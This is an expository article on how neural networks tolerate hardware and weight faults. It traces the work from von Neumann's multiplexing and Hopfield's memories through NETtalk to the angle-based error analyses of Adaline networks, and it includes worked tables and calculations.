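# Fault tolerance of neural networks to hardware and weight faults, from the early studies to adversarial robustness

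## What can fail in a neural network, and how the damage is measured

Fault tolerance in a neural network is the ability of the trained network to keep giving usable answers after some of its parts have gone wrong. A part may be a physical component, such as a wire or a memory cell, or a number that the hardware stores. Engineers care because they use networks where repair is slow or impossible, as in planetary rovers, and where a wrong answer can injure somebody, as in driver-assistance systems. An older reason for interest is that brains lose cells throughout life without obvious harm, and networks loosely modelled on brains might share that property.

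A feedforward network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each unit multiplies every signal from the layer before it by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the products and another adjustable number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and bias $b$, the unit's output is $f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$. Signals run one way, from the input layer to the output layer. During training, an algorithm changes the weights and biases in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. During inference, they stay fixed and the network computes outputs from its inputs.

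A single unit is enough to show what a fault does. Dzwonczyk (1991), in *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, describes one that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each of them +1 for true or −1 for false. Its weights are 1 and 1, its bias is −1, and its activation function returns the sign of the sum. Moving the bias to −0.5 leaves all four answers as they were and avoids ties when a weight disappears. Suppose the first weight drops to zero:

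| Inputs | Sum, intact unit | Output | Sum, first weight lost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.5 | +1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| +1, −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| −1, +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | +1 (wrong) |
| −1, −1 | −2.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

The damaged unit copies its second input instead of computing AND, but it still gives the correct output for three of the four input combinations.

### Fault, error and failure

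The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause, here the lost weight. An error is the wrong internal state it produces, here the sum, which is off by exactly 1 for every input in the table. A failure is a wrong output, which happens here for only one input. Many errors never become failures, either because redundancy in the system absorbs them or because the system never uses the wrong value.

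A fault is dormant while it produces no error. If the first weight of the AND unit sticks at +1, nothing changes, because +1 is the right value. The fault produces an error if someone later retrains the unit and that weight has to change.

Whether a wrong value is an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A hidden unit with the wrong output has failed as a unit, but for the whole network this is an internal error, which the next layer may not pass on. Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out when the next layer stops such an error. For example, the S-shaped activation function $f(s) = (1 - e^{-s})/(1 + e^{-s})$ flattens out near −1 and +1. If a fault lowers the sum from 6 to 5, the output barely changes, from 0.995 to 0.987, but if it lowers the sum from 1 to 0, the output falls from 0.46 to 0. A unit working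 on the flat part of its curve therefore masks errors that a unit on the steep part would pass on.

### The fault models

Real defects are too varied to simulate individually, so researchers use a few fault models, which are simplified descriptions of what a defect does. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a systematic review of 220 articles, distinguishes the fault model, which describes the fault in the hardware, from the error model, which describes its effect at the level the researcher is studying, such as a corrupted weight or a corrupted output of a unit or layer. Older papers often do not distinguish between the two.

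Most of the early work concentrates on weights, partly because they far outnumber the other components. A layer of $n$ units with $n$ inputs each has $n^2$ weights, but only $n$ adders and $n$ threshold elements. Dzwonczyk calculated that weights make up over 90% of the components at $n = 20$ and 98% at $n = 100$. He also pointed out that weight faults can have the same effect as most other faults. For example, a unit stuck at +1 behaves like a unit with a positive bias and zeros for all its other weights.

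The simplest fault model is the lost weight, a weight stuck at zero. In an analog circuit, it represents a broken connection. In a digital accelerator, it usually represents a failed memory access. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (Duddu, Rao and Balas, 2019) describes small memories beside each processing element that return zero instead of the stored weight when the hardware cannot reach them.

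A saturated weight is stuck at the largest positive or negative value that the hardware allows. An analog amplifier driven to its supply voltage has this effect. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci compared it, for digital storage, to a weight register whose most significant bit is stuck at one. They called both of these models "admittedly severe". The severity is deliberate. Dzwonczyk argued that if pushing a weight to zero or to either extreme does not make a unit fail, a small disturbance to the same weight is unlikely to, so the extremes should give a cautious estimate. This seems reasonable for one weight at a time, but the argument applies less well to small disturbances to thousands of weights at once.

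Weight noise is a separate fault model in which every weight shifts by a small random amount. It mostly represents analog hardware, such as memristor arrays, which store each weight as the electrical resistance of a tiny device. Programming never sets that resistance exactly to its target. The same devices can also stick at high or low resistance, so describing a single chip may require both the noise model and the stuck-at models.

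Whole units can fail too. A dead unit outputs zero whatever its input, which has the same effect as losing all of its outgoing weights. A unit stuck at some other value adds a constant to every sum in the next layer. How many units fail at once depends on the hardware. In most analog chips each unit and each weight has its own circuit, so Piuri could map one physical fault onto one error. Digital chips usually save space by using one circuit to do the work of many units in turn, so one physical fault causes many errors. Duddu and colleagues note that a single faulty arithmetic unit can put zeros into several layers. All the circuits share the power supply and clock signals, so Piuri counted faults in these as failures of the whole system, which no arrangement of weights can correct.

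Most recent work uses the last fault model, the bit flip, in which a binary digit stored in digital hardware changes from 0 to 1 or back. *SPINE* (2026) studies flips caused by ionizing radiation, known as single event upsets. A chip's voltage and clock settings can also cause flips. As *DRIFT* (2026) explains, lowering the supply voltage slows the circuits and raising the clock rate gives them less time, and either can make the chip read a result before it is ready. The size of the error depends on which bit flips and on whether the chip stores weights as integers or floating-point numbers. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) found that the kind of bit mattered more than the fault rate alone. *AFarePart* (2025) simulates flips in only the lowest bits, which are roughly a digital version of weight noise.

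Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault, such as a manufacturing defect or a worn-out cell, remains, while a transient fault occurs once and disappears. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, add the intermittent fault, which recurs at irregular intervals. A transient fault can still have lasting effects. If a particle strike flips a bit in a stored weight, the wrong weight affects every later input until something rewrites the memory, whereas a flipped bit in a signal between layers affects only one computation. This is why *AFarePart* treats weight faults and signal faults separately, and why *SPINE* criticizes earlier studies for injecting faults in isolation and never letting them accumulate.

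### Surviving, relearning and repairing

Carter and colleagues distinguished operational fault tolerance, which concerns faults that occur after training, from learning fault tolerance, which concerns faults present during training. They argued that the two need different experiments. A network has operational fault tolerance if it still works after a fault without being retrained. This is the stricter property and the one that matters for a device in use, since most devices have neither the training data nor the time to retrain.

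In recovery by relearning, someone retrains the network around a defect after it fails or degrades. This ability only partly counts as fault tolerance. Dzwonczyk observed that being able to adapt does not guarantee that a unit can learn its way around every fault, and retraining left some error in Piuri's simulations. Avižienis and colleagues would classify much of this recovery as maintenance because it requires an outside agent, though they concede that the boundary between maintenance and fault tolerance shifts if the repairer is counted as part of the system.

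Independently of this, fault tolerance can be passive or active. Passive tolerance relies on redundancy already in place and does not require detecting the fault. Spare units that share the work are one example. Another is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of the network vote and two healthy copies outvote a broken one without the system having to identify it. Active tolerance requires detecting a fault and then responding to it. Running two copies and comparing them reveals a disagreement but not which copy is right, so the system has to compute again. Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let a memory locate and restore a flipped bit. Relearning is also a form of active tolerance.

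Duddu and colleagues think that passive methods generally achieve more, because active ones need extra circuitry to locate faults and cannot cover every case. Piuri wanted designers to measure how much error the network masks on its own, then add protective hardware where that masking is insufficient. Their views differ partly because Duddu and colleagues simulate weights and units stuck at zero, whereas Piuri also considered shared buses and other parts whose failure a network could hardly tolerate.

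The faults in this section occur inside the network, not in its inputs. Kulakov and colleagues limit the term "fault tolerance" to such internal damage and say that people often mistakenly equate it with robustness to noisy data. Noisy data and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly) leave the weights unchanged.

### Scoring the damage

A network trained to approximate a function is never exactly right even without faults, and almost any fault will shift its output a little, so it is useful to measure how much worse the network gets. Duddu and colleagues formally define a network as $\epsilon$-fault tolerant if the faulty network's output stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the fault-free network's output. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the fault must make no difference at all. Complete fault tolerance, in the usual sense, means that the network survives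 every fault of a given class. Partial tolerance is the share of outputs that stay correct across those faults. For the AND unit, six of the eight outputs stay correct across the loss of either input weight, so its partial tolerance is 75%.

Quantifying the fault tolerance of a larger network requires choosing how to measure errors in its output and which faults to inject. Segee (1992) describes both choices in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*.

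On the first, let $F(x_i)$ be the network's output for test input $x_i$ and $y_i$ the desired output, with $N$ test inputs in all. The maximum deviation is the largest value of $|F(x_i) - y_i|$. The root-mean-square (RMS) error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F(x_i)-y_i\right)^2}.$$

The maximum error gives a guarantee, but it can be the same for a network with one bad point as for a network that is equally bad everywhere. The RMS error can be small even when the error on a few inputs is large. An error of 2 on one input in a hundred, with no error elsewhere, gives an RMS error of 0.2, and so does an error of 0.2 on every input. In experiments by Carter and colleagues, a single fault disturbed only a narrow range of inputs, and they warned that a small rise in RMS error could hide a severe local one. A robot arm passing through that range could make a large error even if its average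 error over all positions was small. Networks that sort inputs into classes are usually scored by a third measure, the share of correct answers, which is unaffected by any change too small to push an output across a decision threshold.

The second choice matters at least as much. One can average over all single faults or report the most damaging one. Consider an invented network with ten weights and a hundred test inputs, whose correct outputs are +1 or −1 and which is perfect when healthy. Losing any of the first nine weights shifts every output by 0.1 and changes no answer. Losing the tenth reverses the output on 25 inputs. Now add ninety idle weights that contribute nothing to any output:

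| Score after losing one weight | Ten weights | With ninety idle weights added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average over faults | 97.5% | 99.75% |
| Correct answers, worst fault | 75% | 75% |
| RMS error, average over faults | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| RMS error, worst fault | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum deviation, worst fault | 2 | 2 |

Adding useless weights to a network can make its average fault tolerance look much better, but the worst case stays the same because the computation has not changed. Segee made this objection to averages in general. Other things equal, a chip with ten times as many weights will also suffer about ten times as many weight faults, so the weights that matter are as likely to fail as before.

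Current practice still averages the damage, but idle weights no longer dilute the result. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) prevents this dilution by giving each stored number the same fixed probability of corruption, whatever the size of the network. It changes exactly one bit in each selected number and reports the loss of accuracy averaged over repeated random trials. This average is a sensible estimate of the accuracy lost to random faults, but a poor way to find a rare critical weight, which most trials will miss.

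Searching directly for the worst case takes far more tests once several faults can occur together. A network with 50 weights has 50 possible single losses but 99,884,400 possible combinations of seven. Segee instead found the most damaging single loss, kept it, then found the most damaging second loss given the first, and continued this way, reaching seven losses in 329 tests. This method can miss a set of weights that are harmless to lose one at a time but very damaging to lose together. Carter and colleagues chose faults by rule instead of searching, zeroing the largest weights first and saturating the smallest first, because in their network each fault disturbed the output by exactly the change in the weight.

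A mathematical bound can sometimes replace the search. Such bounds usually rely on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Piuri's S-shaped activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, its slope at the steepest point, so an error of 1 in a unit's sum can change that unit's output by at most 0.5.

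## Why networks were thought to be inherently fault tolerant, 1950s to 1988

Before the late 1980s, few researchers looked for worst-case faults in neural networks, because many assumed that such networks naturally tolerate damage, an assumption first made about brains.

### Brains that survive damage

The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent 33 years looking for the place where the brain stores memories. In his best-known experiments, published in 1929, he trained rats to run a maze, destroyed part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and tested them again. How badly a rat did depended mainly on how much cortex it had lost, and much less on which part. Lashley called this relation mass action. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* pairs it with his other principle, equipotentiality, by which the intact parts of an area can take over the work of the damaged parts.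 The more tissue is destroyed, the less remains to take over. In 1950 Lashley concluded that the brain spreads memories over whole functional areas of the cortex rather than keeping them in isolated connections between an input and an output. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), this view became firmly established among memory researchers.

The evidence was narrower than the view that grew out of it. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, acknowledged that an animal's ability to perform some tasks depends entirely on whether it has a particular brain area. The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch and smell, so lesions in different places might each remove a different cue. If so, the rats had several ways of solving the maze, and their success after a lesion is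 weak evidence about how the brain stores any one memory.

Engineers mostly relied on the looser analogy with brains that lose cells without obvious harm. Segee adds that even severe injury often weakens an ability without destroying it. But a brain keeps learning after an injury, which a network in operation usually does not do.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how a brain could compute reliably. Warren McCulloch, who had helped invent the mathematical model of a neuron, recalled in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann had asked why a person can still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whisky, even though the whisky changes the thresholds of his neurons. Von Neumann gave a partial answer in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from January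 1952 that were published in 1956.

He assumed that every component misfires with the same small probability $\epsilon$ each time it operates, independently of the others. Without correction, these errors accumulate until the output is meaningless. For example, if a memory loop recirculates one bit with $\epsilon = 0.005$, the probability that the bit is correct falls to 68% after 100 cycles and to about 50% after 1,000.

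The obvious remedy is triple modular redundancy. If each of the three copies is wrong with probability $\eta$, the result of their vote is wrong with probability

$$\epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

The $\epsilon$ at the front reflects that the voting component can misfire too, so the final answer is never more reliable than that one component. Voting also stops helping once $\epsilon$ reaches 1/6. The scheme is impractical for long calculations, because to control errors throughout, von Neumann had to triple the machine again for every further step. A chain of 160 steps would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ components.

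His better method, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of $N$ wires that all carry the same message, so no single wire or component can spoil the answer. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are active and no if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

To compute with bundles, the machine uses $N$ copies of each component side by side, and each copy takes one wire from each input bundle. This step makes errors worse. If two bundles each have 10% of their wires in the wrong state and the right answer depends on both, about 19% of the output wires will be wrong. A restoring stage therefore follows. It shuffles the wires at random and feeds them in threes to majority units, each of which outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. A majority unit goes wrong only if two or three of its inputs are wrong, so a fraction $\alpha$ of wrong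 wires becomes $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$. For a bundle of 1,000 wires of which 190 are wrong, the expected numbers are:

| | Wrong wires, perfect majority units | Wrong wires, majority units that misfire 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before restoration | 190 | 190 |
| After one stage | 95 | 99 |
| After two stages | 25 | 32 |
| After three stages | 2 | 8 |
| After four stages | 0 | 5 |

Imperfect majority units never remove every error from the bundle, but they keep the fraction of wrong wires at about their own error rate however long the calculation runs. The wires are shuffled because the formula holds only if the errors on the three wires entering a unit are independent.

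Von Neumann then calculated how thick the bundles had to be. For two-input components that misfire 0.5% of the time, he put the chance that a multiplexed operation malfunctions at 2.7% with 1,000 wires, about 4 in a million with 5,000 and less than 2 in ten billion with 10,000. If the components misfire more than about 1.07% of the time, no bundle is thick enough. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and that a human brain that makes one serious error in 10,000 years would need about 28,000. He considered such bundles impractical for the electronics of his day but not necessarily unreasonable for the brain, at least in terms of size.

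McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his calculation as a theory of the brain because he had to assume neurons better than one could expect in real brains. It also left open how the brain keeps working after whisky, since alcohol shifts all the thresholds together and the calculation assumes that neurons misfire independently. Von Neumann said that dependent errors would be a good deal more realistic.

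In their 1963 book *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, Shmuel Winograd and Jack Cowan reduced the redundancy needed for reliable computation. A bundle sends one bit thousands of times, which is the most wasteful kind of error-correcting code. Claude Shannon had shown that a code which mixes many bits together can make errors on a communication line as rare as one likes without an ever-growing overhead. Winograd and Cowan applied this idea to computation with a design in which each unit computes part of several functions and each function is spread over several units, so that the whole block shares the redundancy. Units that do several jobs need more inputs and more internal machinery, however, and the result holds only if they misfire no more often than simple ones, which is a demanding condition for real hardware. Still, the design gave a mathematical reason to think that spreading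 information over many shared parts could protect it.

### Memories that survive cut connections

Redundancy alone does not keep a long computation correct, because information stored anywhere in an unreliable machine decays and the machine has to maintain it actively (Gács, 1986). Von Neumann added restoring stages for this purpose. The physicist John Hopfield described a network that does something similar as part of its normal operation.

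*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network of $N$ units, each either on (1) or off (0) and connected to all the others. A memory is a pattern of ones and zeros across the units. The network starts from a damaged or partial version of a stored pattern, and the units update one at a time, in random order, until nothing changes. When recall succeeds, the final state is the stored pattern or close to it.

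No training algorithm searches for the weights. A formula sets them directly from the $n$ patterns:

$$T_{ij} = \sum_{s=1}^{n} (2V_i^s - 1)(2V_j^s - 1),$$

where $V_i^s$ is the state of unit $i$ in pattern $s$. Each pattern adds 1 to the connection between two units that are in the same state and subtracts 1 if their states differ. During recall, unit $i$ adds up the weights from all the units that are on, and switches on if the total is positive.

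Suppose the network is in one of its stored patterns, with about half of its units on. That pattern's contributions to the total all push unit $i$ towards its correct state, giving a signal of $N/2$. The other $n-1$ patterns push at random in both directions, so their contributions mostly cancel, leaving crosstalk with a typical size of $\sqrt{(n-1)N/2}$. The unit takes the wrong state if the crosstalk opposes the signal and exceeds it.

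Now cut connections at random, leaving a fraction $c$ of them. The signal shrinks in proportion to $c$, but the crosstalk shrinks too, in proportion to $\sqrt{c}$, so their ratio falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$. The first row below is Hopfield's own example, with 100 units and 10 patterns, and the other rows extend his calculation to damaged networks:

| Connections left | Signal | Typical crosstalk | Ratio | Chance that a given unit goes wrong |
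|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 21.2 | 2.36 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 45 | 20.1 | 2.24 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 25 | 15.0 | 1.67 | 4.8% |
| 25% | 12.5 | 10.6 | 1.18 | 12% |

Hopfield tested the 50% case in simulation by keeping only one of the two connections between each pair of units. Errors became more likely, but the network still settled into stable states, and the results agreed with the predicted 29% fall in the ratio (a factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$). He also replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1, which lowered the ratio by only about 20%. He concluded that such networks fail in a "soft" fashion and that chips built on this principle would be much less sensitive to broken elements than ordinary chips. Kulakov and colleagues mention later work by Tai in which the Hopfield model tolerated losses of up to 40%.

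The network can tolerate more damage when it stores fewer patterns. Sompolinsky, in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (1988), reported that a large Hopfield network of $N$ units recalls its patterns with few errors as long as it stores fewer than about $0.14N$ of them. Beyond that point, it loses all its memories at once rather than gradually. Halving the connections lowers the signal-to-crosstalk ratio about as much as doubling the number of patterns, so a lightly loaded network should tolerate heavy damage, while one near its limit may tolerate very little. Sompolinsky also noted that in a large network, cutting connections in one direction only can prevent the units from settling. If the disturbance is weak enough, they keep fluctuating in a small region around the stored pattern, which may still be good enough for recall.

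The calculation works because the storage formula treats all connections alike, so none matters much more than the rest. A training algorithm that adjusts weights to reduce errors does not guarantee this.

### Damage to a trained network

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) reported the best-known damage experiment on a trained network in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. Their network, NETtalk, took seven letters of text at a time as input and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights, including the units' thresholds. After 50 passes through a text of 1,024 words, it chose the correct sound 95% of the time.

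Sejnowski and Rosenberg then added a different random number to each weight. Numbers spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 had little effect on performance, even though they changed each weight by 0.25 on average and the average size of a weight was only 0.8. Larger changes made performance decline gradually. The researchers estimated from this that each weight needs only about 4 bits of precision, enough to distinguish 16 values between −2 and +2.

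They also tried heavier damage, with random numbers between −1.2 and +1.2, and then retrained the network. It recovered much faster than it had learned from the same accuracy during its original training. They mention similar tolerance and quick recovery in networks trained instead with the Boltzmann learning algorithm.

This is good evidence that NETtalk tolerated weight noise, but weaker evidence for the abstract's broader conclusion that "no single link or processing unit is essential", because the experiment disturbed all the weights together rather than removing links or units one by one. Random changes are also a fairly gentle test, because increases and decreases partly cancel. About a fifth of the hidden units, or 16, were highly active for any given input. If each of them sends a signal of 1 to an output unit, random changes of up to 0.5 in their weights typically shift that unit's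 sum by about 1.2. If all 16 weights changed by 0.5 in the same direction, the shift would be 8.

The scoring also helped. The 26 output units stood for features such as voicing and the position of the mouth, and the program picked the sound whose features came closest to their output. The output could therefore change considerably before the program picked a different sound. The percentage of correct sounds is also an average over the whole text, so a fault that ruined only the soft "c", as in "city", would hardly change it.

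### The argument from distributed representation

NETtalk seemed to confirm an argument that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and the PDP Research Group had popularized a year earlier in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). They expected "graceful degradation" from networks that use distributed representations, in which many units together represent each item and each unit helps to represent many items. Learning an item changes many weights slightly. Because each memory is spread over many weights, losing one weight slightly degrades many memories without destroying any of them.

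The strongest form of the argument combines several of the effects described above. An output depends on a sum of many small contributions, so losing one has little effect, and random errors in the others partly cancel. Thresholds, or the settling of a network with feedback, then remove much of the remaining error. The network needs no spare parts, because the overlap between items that lets it generalize to new ones also protects them. The argument also fits what neurologists often see in patients, whose abilities tend to weaken gradually after an injury, whereas a conventional program that keeps each fact at one memory address would lose facts one at a time.

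Most of this seems right if the contributions are many and small, but ordinary training does not require them to be. If ten hidden units always produce the same signal and feed one output unit, ten weights of 1 give the same output as one weight of 10 and nine zeros, so both networks have the same training error. Losing one weight removes a tenth of the first network's sum but can remove all of the second's. An algorithm that only measures the error of the intact network does not favor the safer arrangement, though it may happen to find it. Nijhuis and colleagues (1990), in *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, concluded that fault tolerance is "not self-evident" and that a suitable learning scheme has to bring it about.

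Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that most of NETtalk's hidden units took part in more than one regularity of pronunciation. When they trained three networks from different random starting weights, the final weights were completely different, but the hidden layers grouped sounds in much the same way. The task therefore doesn't require any particular weight, though a trained network may still need the weights it has learned.

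Some researchers also doubted the hardware argument. Kulakov and colleagues cite Moore, who thought that neural computers would need high-quality components because they have so many of them. They also cite von Seelen and Mallot, who questioned whether redundancy explains the reliability of neural networks at all. Von Seelen and Mallot thought that a network uses all its resources to balance accuracy against computing time, so units that look redundant are not necessarily spare.

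Unlike NETtalk's designers, von Neumann built in redundancy deliberately and could calculate from the error rate of his components how many wires a given level of reliability would take. Nobody could make this calculation for NETtalk. Its designers chose the number of hidden units for learning pronunciation, and any redundancy in the weights was a by-product of training.

In 1988 Michael Carter, an electrical engineer at the University of New Hampshire, challenged the general belief that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant in *The illusion of fault-tolerance in neural networks for pattern recognition and signal processing*. He separated operational fault tolerance from learning fault tolerance. This distinction makes NETtalk's fast recovery much less reassuring for a device that cannot retrain. A year later Carter and colleagues described the published evidence as "anecdotal" and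 drawn mostly from pattern classification, with surprisingly little rigorous work on anything else. Segee, at the same university, later found trained networks in which losing a single weight could ruin everything the network had learned.

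## Calculating the effect of weight errors, 1989 to 1995

Von Neumann's calculation did not apply to trained networks, because nobody designs their weights. Around 1990, several groups realized that they could still estimate the average effect of a fault by treating the weights as random numbers.

Much of this work started from the Adaline (short for adaptive linear element), a unit that Bernard Widrow and his students at Stanford had studied for thirty years. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) describes an Adaline as returning only the sign of its weighted sum, so the earlier AND unit is an Adaline with two inputs. A network of Adalines is called a Madaline.

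### A fault as a change of angle

The bias acts as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals +1. The inputs then form a vector $x$, the weights form a vector $w$, and the unit returns the sign of their dot product $w \cdot x$, which is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90°. A plane perpendicular to $w$ therefore separates the inputs that give +1 from those that give −1. The same is true with more than three weights, except that the plane becomes a hyperplane.

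A fault changes $w$ into some other vector $w'$. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the plane also turns by $\varphi$, and the only inputs whose answer changes are those in the two wedges between the old plane and the new one. Each wedge takes up $\varphi$ out of a full turn of $2\pi$. If the inputs lie evenly in all directions, the share that the faulty unit misclassifies is

$$P = \frac{\varphi}{\pi}.$$

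Only the direction of the weight vector matters. Doubling every weight has no effect on the answers.

Inputs made up of +1s and −1s are the corners of a cube. In a 1962 dissertation, Widrow's student Hoff argued that with many inputs these corners spread out almost evenly over a sphere. Dzwonczyk used this approximation and credited it to Hoff. It works well even for the AND unit, whose weights are 1, 1 and −0.5. This weight vector has length 1.5, and setting the first weight to zero turns it by 41.8°, so the formula predicts errors on 23% of inputs, close to the true figure of 25%.

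### Noise, lost weights and saturated weights

Suppose every weight shifts by an independent random amount, and the typical shift is a fraction $r$ of the typical weight. With many weights, the shifts that lengthen $w$ mostly cancel those that shorten it, so the total shift is a vector nearly at right angles to $w$ and $r$ times as long. Then $\tan \varphi = r$, and for small $r$ the unit misclassifies about $r/\pi$ of its inputs, which is 0.3% when $r$ is 1% and 3.2% when $r$ is 10%.

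The number of weights does not appear in this result. Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, found the same for whole Madalines. The probability of an error at an output unit rises with the percentage change in the weights and with the number of layers, but it hardly depends on the number of weights per unit or units per layer once both reach about 100. This counts against the argument from distributed representation, because spreading a sum over more weights makes each weight's error less important but also adds more errors, and the two effects cancel out.

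A wider unit tolerates the loss of a single weight better. Removing weight $w_k$ turns the weight vector by an angle whose sine is $|w_k|/\lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the vector's length. If the weights are random, the average size of one weight is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ of that length, so the unit misclassifies about $0.25/\sqrt{n}$ of its input patterns. Dzwonczyk estimated these averages by drawing 100,000 random weights for each size of unit. Losing one weight caused errors on 8.1% of input patterns for a unit with 10 inputs, 2.5% with 100 and 1.1% with 500. But a wider unit also has more weights to lose, and if the hardware loses a fixed share of them, width again makes no difference.

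His simulated values for a unit with 100 inputs were:

| Number of faulty weights | Lost | Sign reversed | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 19.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 | 24.8% | 49.6% | 47.7% |

A unit that has lost half its weights still gives its original answer for three out of four inputs, compared with two out of four for random guessing.

Hoff's approximation makes the figures for single faults about 20% too low, however many weights the unit has. It treats the inputs as spread evenly over a sphere, where the input attached to the faulty weight is often close to zero and the fault does little harm, but an Adaline's inputs are always +1 or −1. For $n$ random weights, the exact error probability after losing one is $\arcsin(1/\sqrt{n})/\pi$, or about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 weights, this is 3.2% for a lost weight, compared with 6.4% for a reversed one.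 The approximation is much better for noise on all the weights, where no single input matters much. Zeng, Wang and Zhang (2006), in *Computation of Adalines' sensitivity to weight perturbation*, replaced the sphere with a hypercube whose corners are the possible inputs, and gave an algorithm that computes the error probability accurately.

The value for saturation depends on the hardware's assumed limit, which Dzwonczyk set equal to the length of the entire weight vector. A single saturated weight then counts for as much as all the others together and turns the plane by about 45°. For 100 inputs, this limit is ten times the size of a typical weight. If it were three times, which seems more realistic for a chip that uses its range well, a saturated weight would cause errors on roughly one input in ten.

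### How errors grow from layer to layer

A wrong signal from one layer becomes a wrong input to the next. If an input arrives as −1 instead of +1, the effect on the sum is the same as if its weight had changed sign, so Dzwonczyk could use the angle again. Reversing a fraction $p$ of the weights in a vector of length 1 leaves a vector whose dot product with the original is about $1 - 2p$. This is the cosine of the angle between them, so a unit with a fraction $p$ of wrong inputs errs with probability

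$$p' = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1 - 2p).$$

If 1% of the signals entering a layer are wrong, 6.4% of those leaving it will be wrong. The error rate rises to 16% after the second layer, 26% after the third and 34% after the fourth. It approaches 50% but never passes it.

When $p$ is small, $p'$ is close to $0.64\sqrt{p}$, which is much larger than $p$. The square root arises because the positive and negative terms in a unit's sum mostly cancel. With 100 weights of size 1, for example, the sum could be as large as 100 but is typically only about 10 away from zero. One wrong input moves it by 2, which is often enough to carry it across zero.

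Von Neumann's majority units would instead reduce the same 1% of wrong signals to 0.03%, because the three inputs to each unit all carry the same message. The inputs to a random Adaline carry unrelated messages, so having many of them does not provide redundancy.

Weight noise in every layer makes the growth faster still. When a unit has both wrong inputs and noisy weights, the cosines of the two angles multiply, which gives these shares of wrong signals in a wide random Madaline:

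| | 1% noise on all weights | 10% noise on all weights |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| After the second layer | 3.6% | 12% |
| After the third layer | 12% | 23% |

NETtalk provides a rough check on these numbers. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's milder noise had a standard deviation of 0.29, about a third of the average weight. In a random Madaline with two layers, this much noise would make about 10% of the hidden units and 23% of the output units wrong, yet it had little effect on NETtalk's pronunciation. The comparison isn't quite fair, since NETtalk had smooth units and its scoring didn't penalize small output errors. Still, it suggests that a random threshold network overestimates the effect of weight errors on a trained smooth one.

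### One lost weight in a whole network

Dzwonczyk then used the recursion to calculate the probability that an entire network fails. His example network has 100 units in the first layer, 100 in the second and 10 in the output layer. One unit in the first layer loses one weight, and the network counts as failed if any of its ten outputs is wrong. The probability of failure was 0.21, which he called "clearly unacceptable".

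This figure cannot be right, because in his own simulation the damaged unit gives a wrong answer for only 2.5% of inputs. For all other inputs, every signal in the network is the same as without the fault, so the network cannot fail on more than 2.5% of inputs. The same method gave 0.89 for a network with 100 outputs. He called this result "ridiculous" but blamed the network's design.

The mistake is in how he averaged. He multiplied 0.025, the chance that the damaged unit errs, by 0.05, the chance that one wrong input misleads a unit in the second layer, and got an average error rate of about 0.1% for that layer. He then put this average into the recursion, as if 0.1% of the layer's signals were wrong for every input. But about 5% of them are wrong when the damaged unit errs, and none are wrong otherwise. Because the recursion takes a square root, it gives a much higher answer for errors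 spread thinly over all inputs than for the same number of errors concentrated on a few.

The correct calculation begins with an input for which the damaged unit errs. Each of the 100 units in the second layer then has one wrong input and errs with probability 0.051, so about five of them are wrong. An output unit with 5% of its inputs wrong errs with probability 0.14, and the chance that at least one of the ten outputs errs is a little under 80%. Multiplying by 0.025, the probability that the damaged unit errs, gives a failure probability of about 0.02. Using the exact values for single faults instead of Hoff's approximation raises this to about 0.026.

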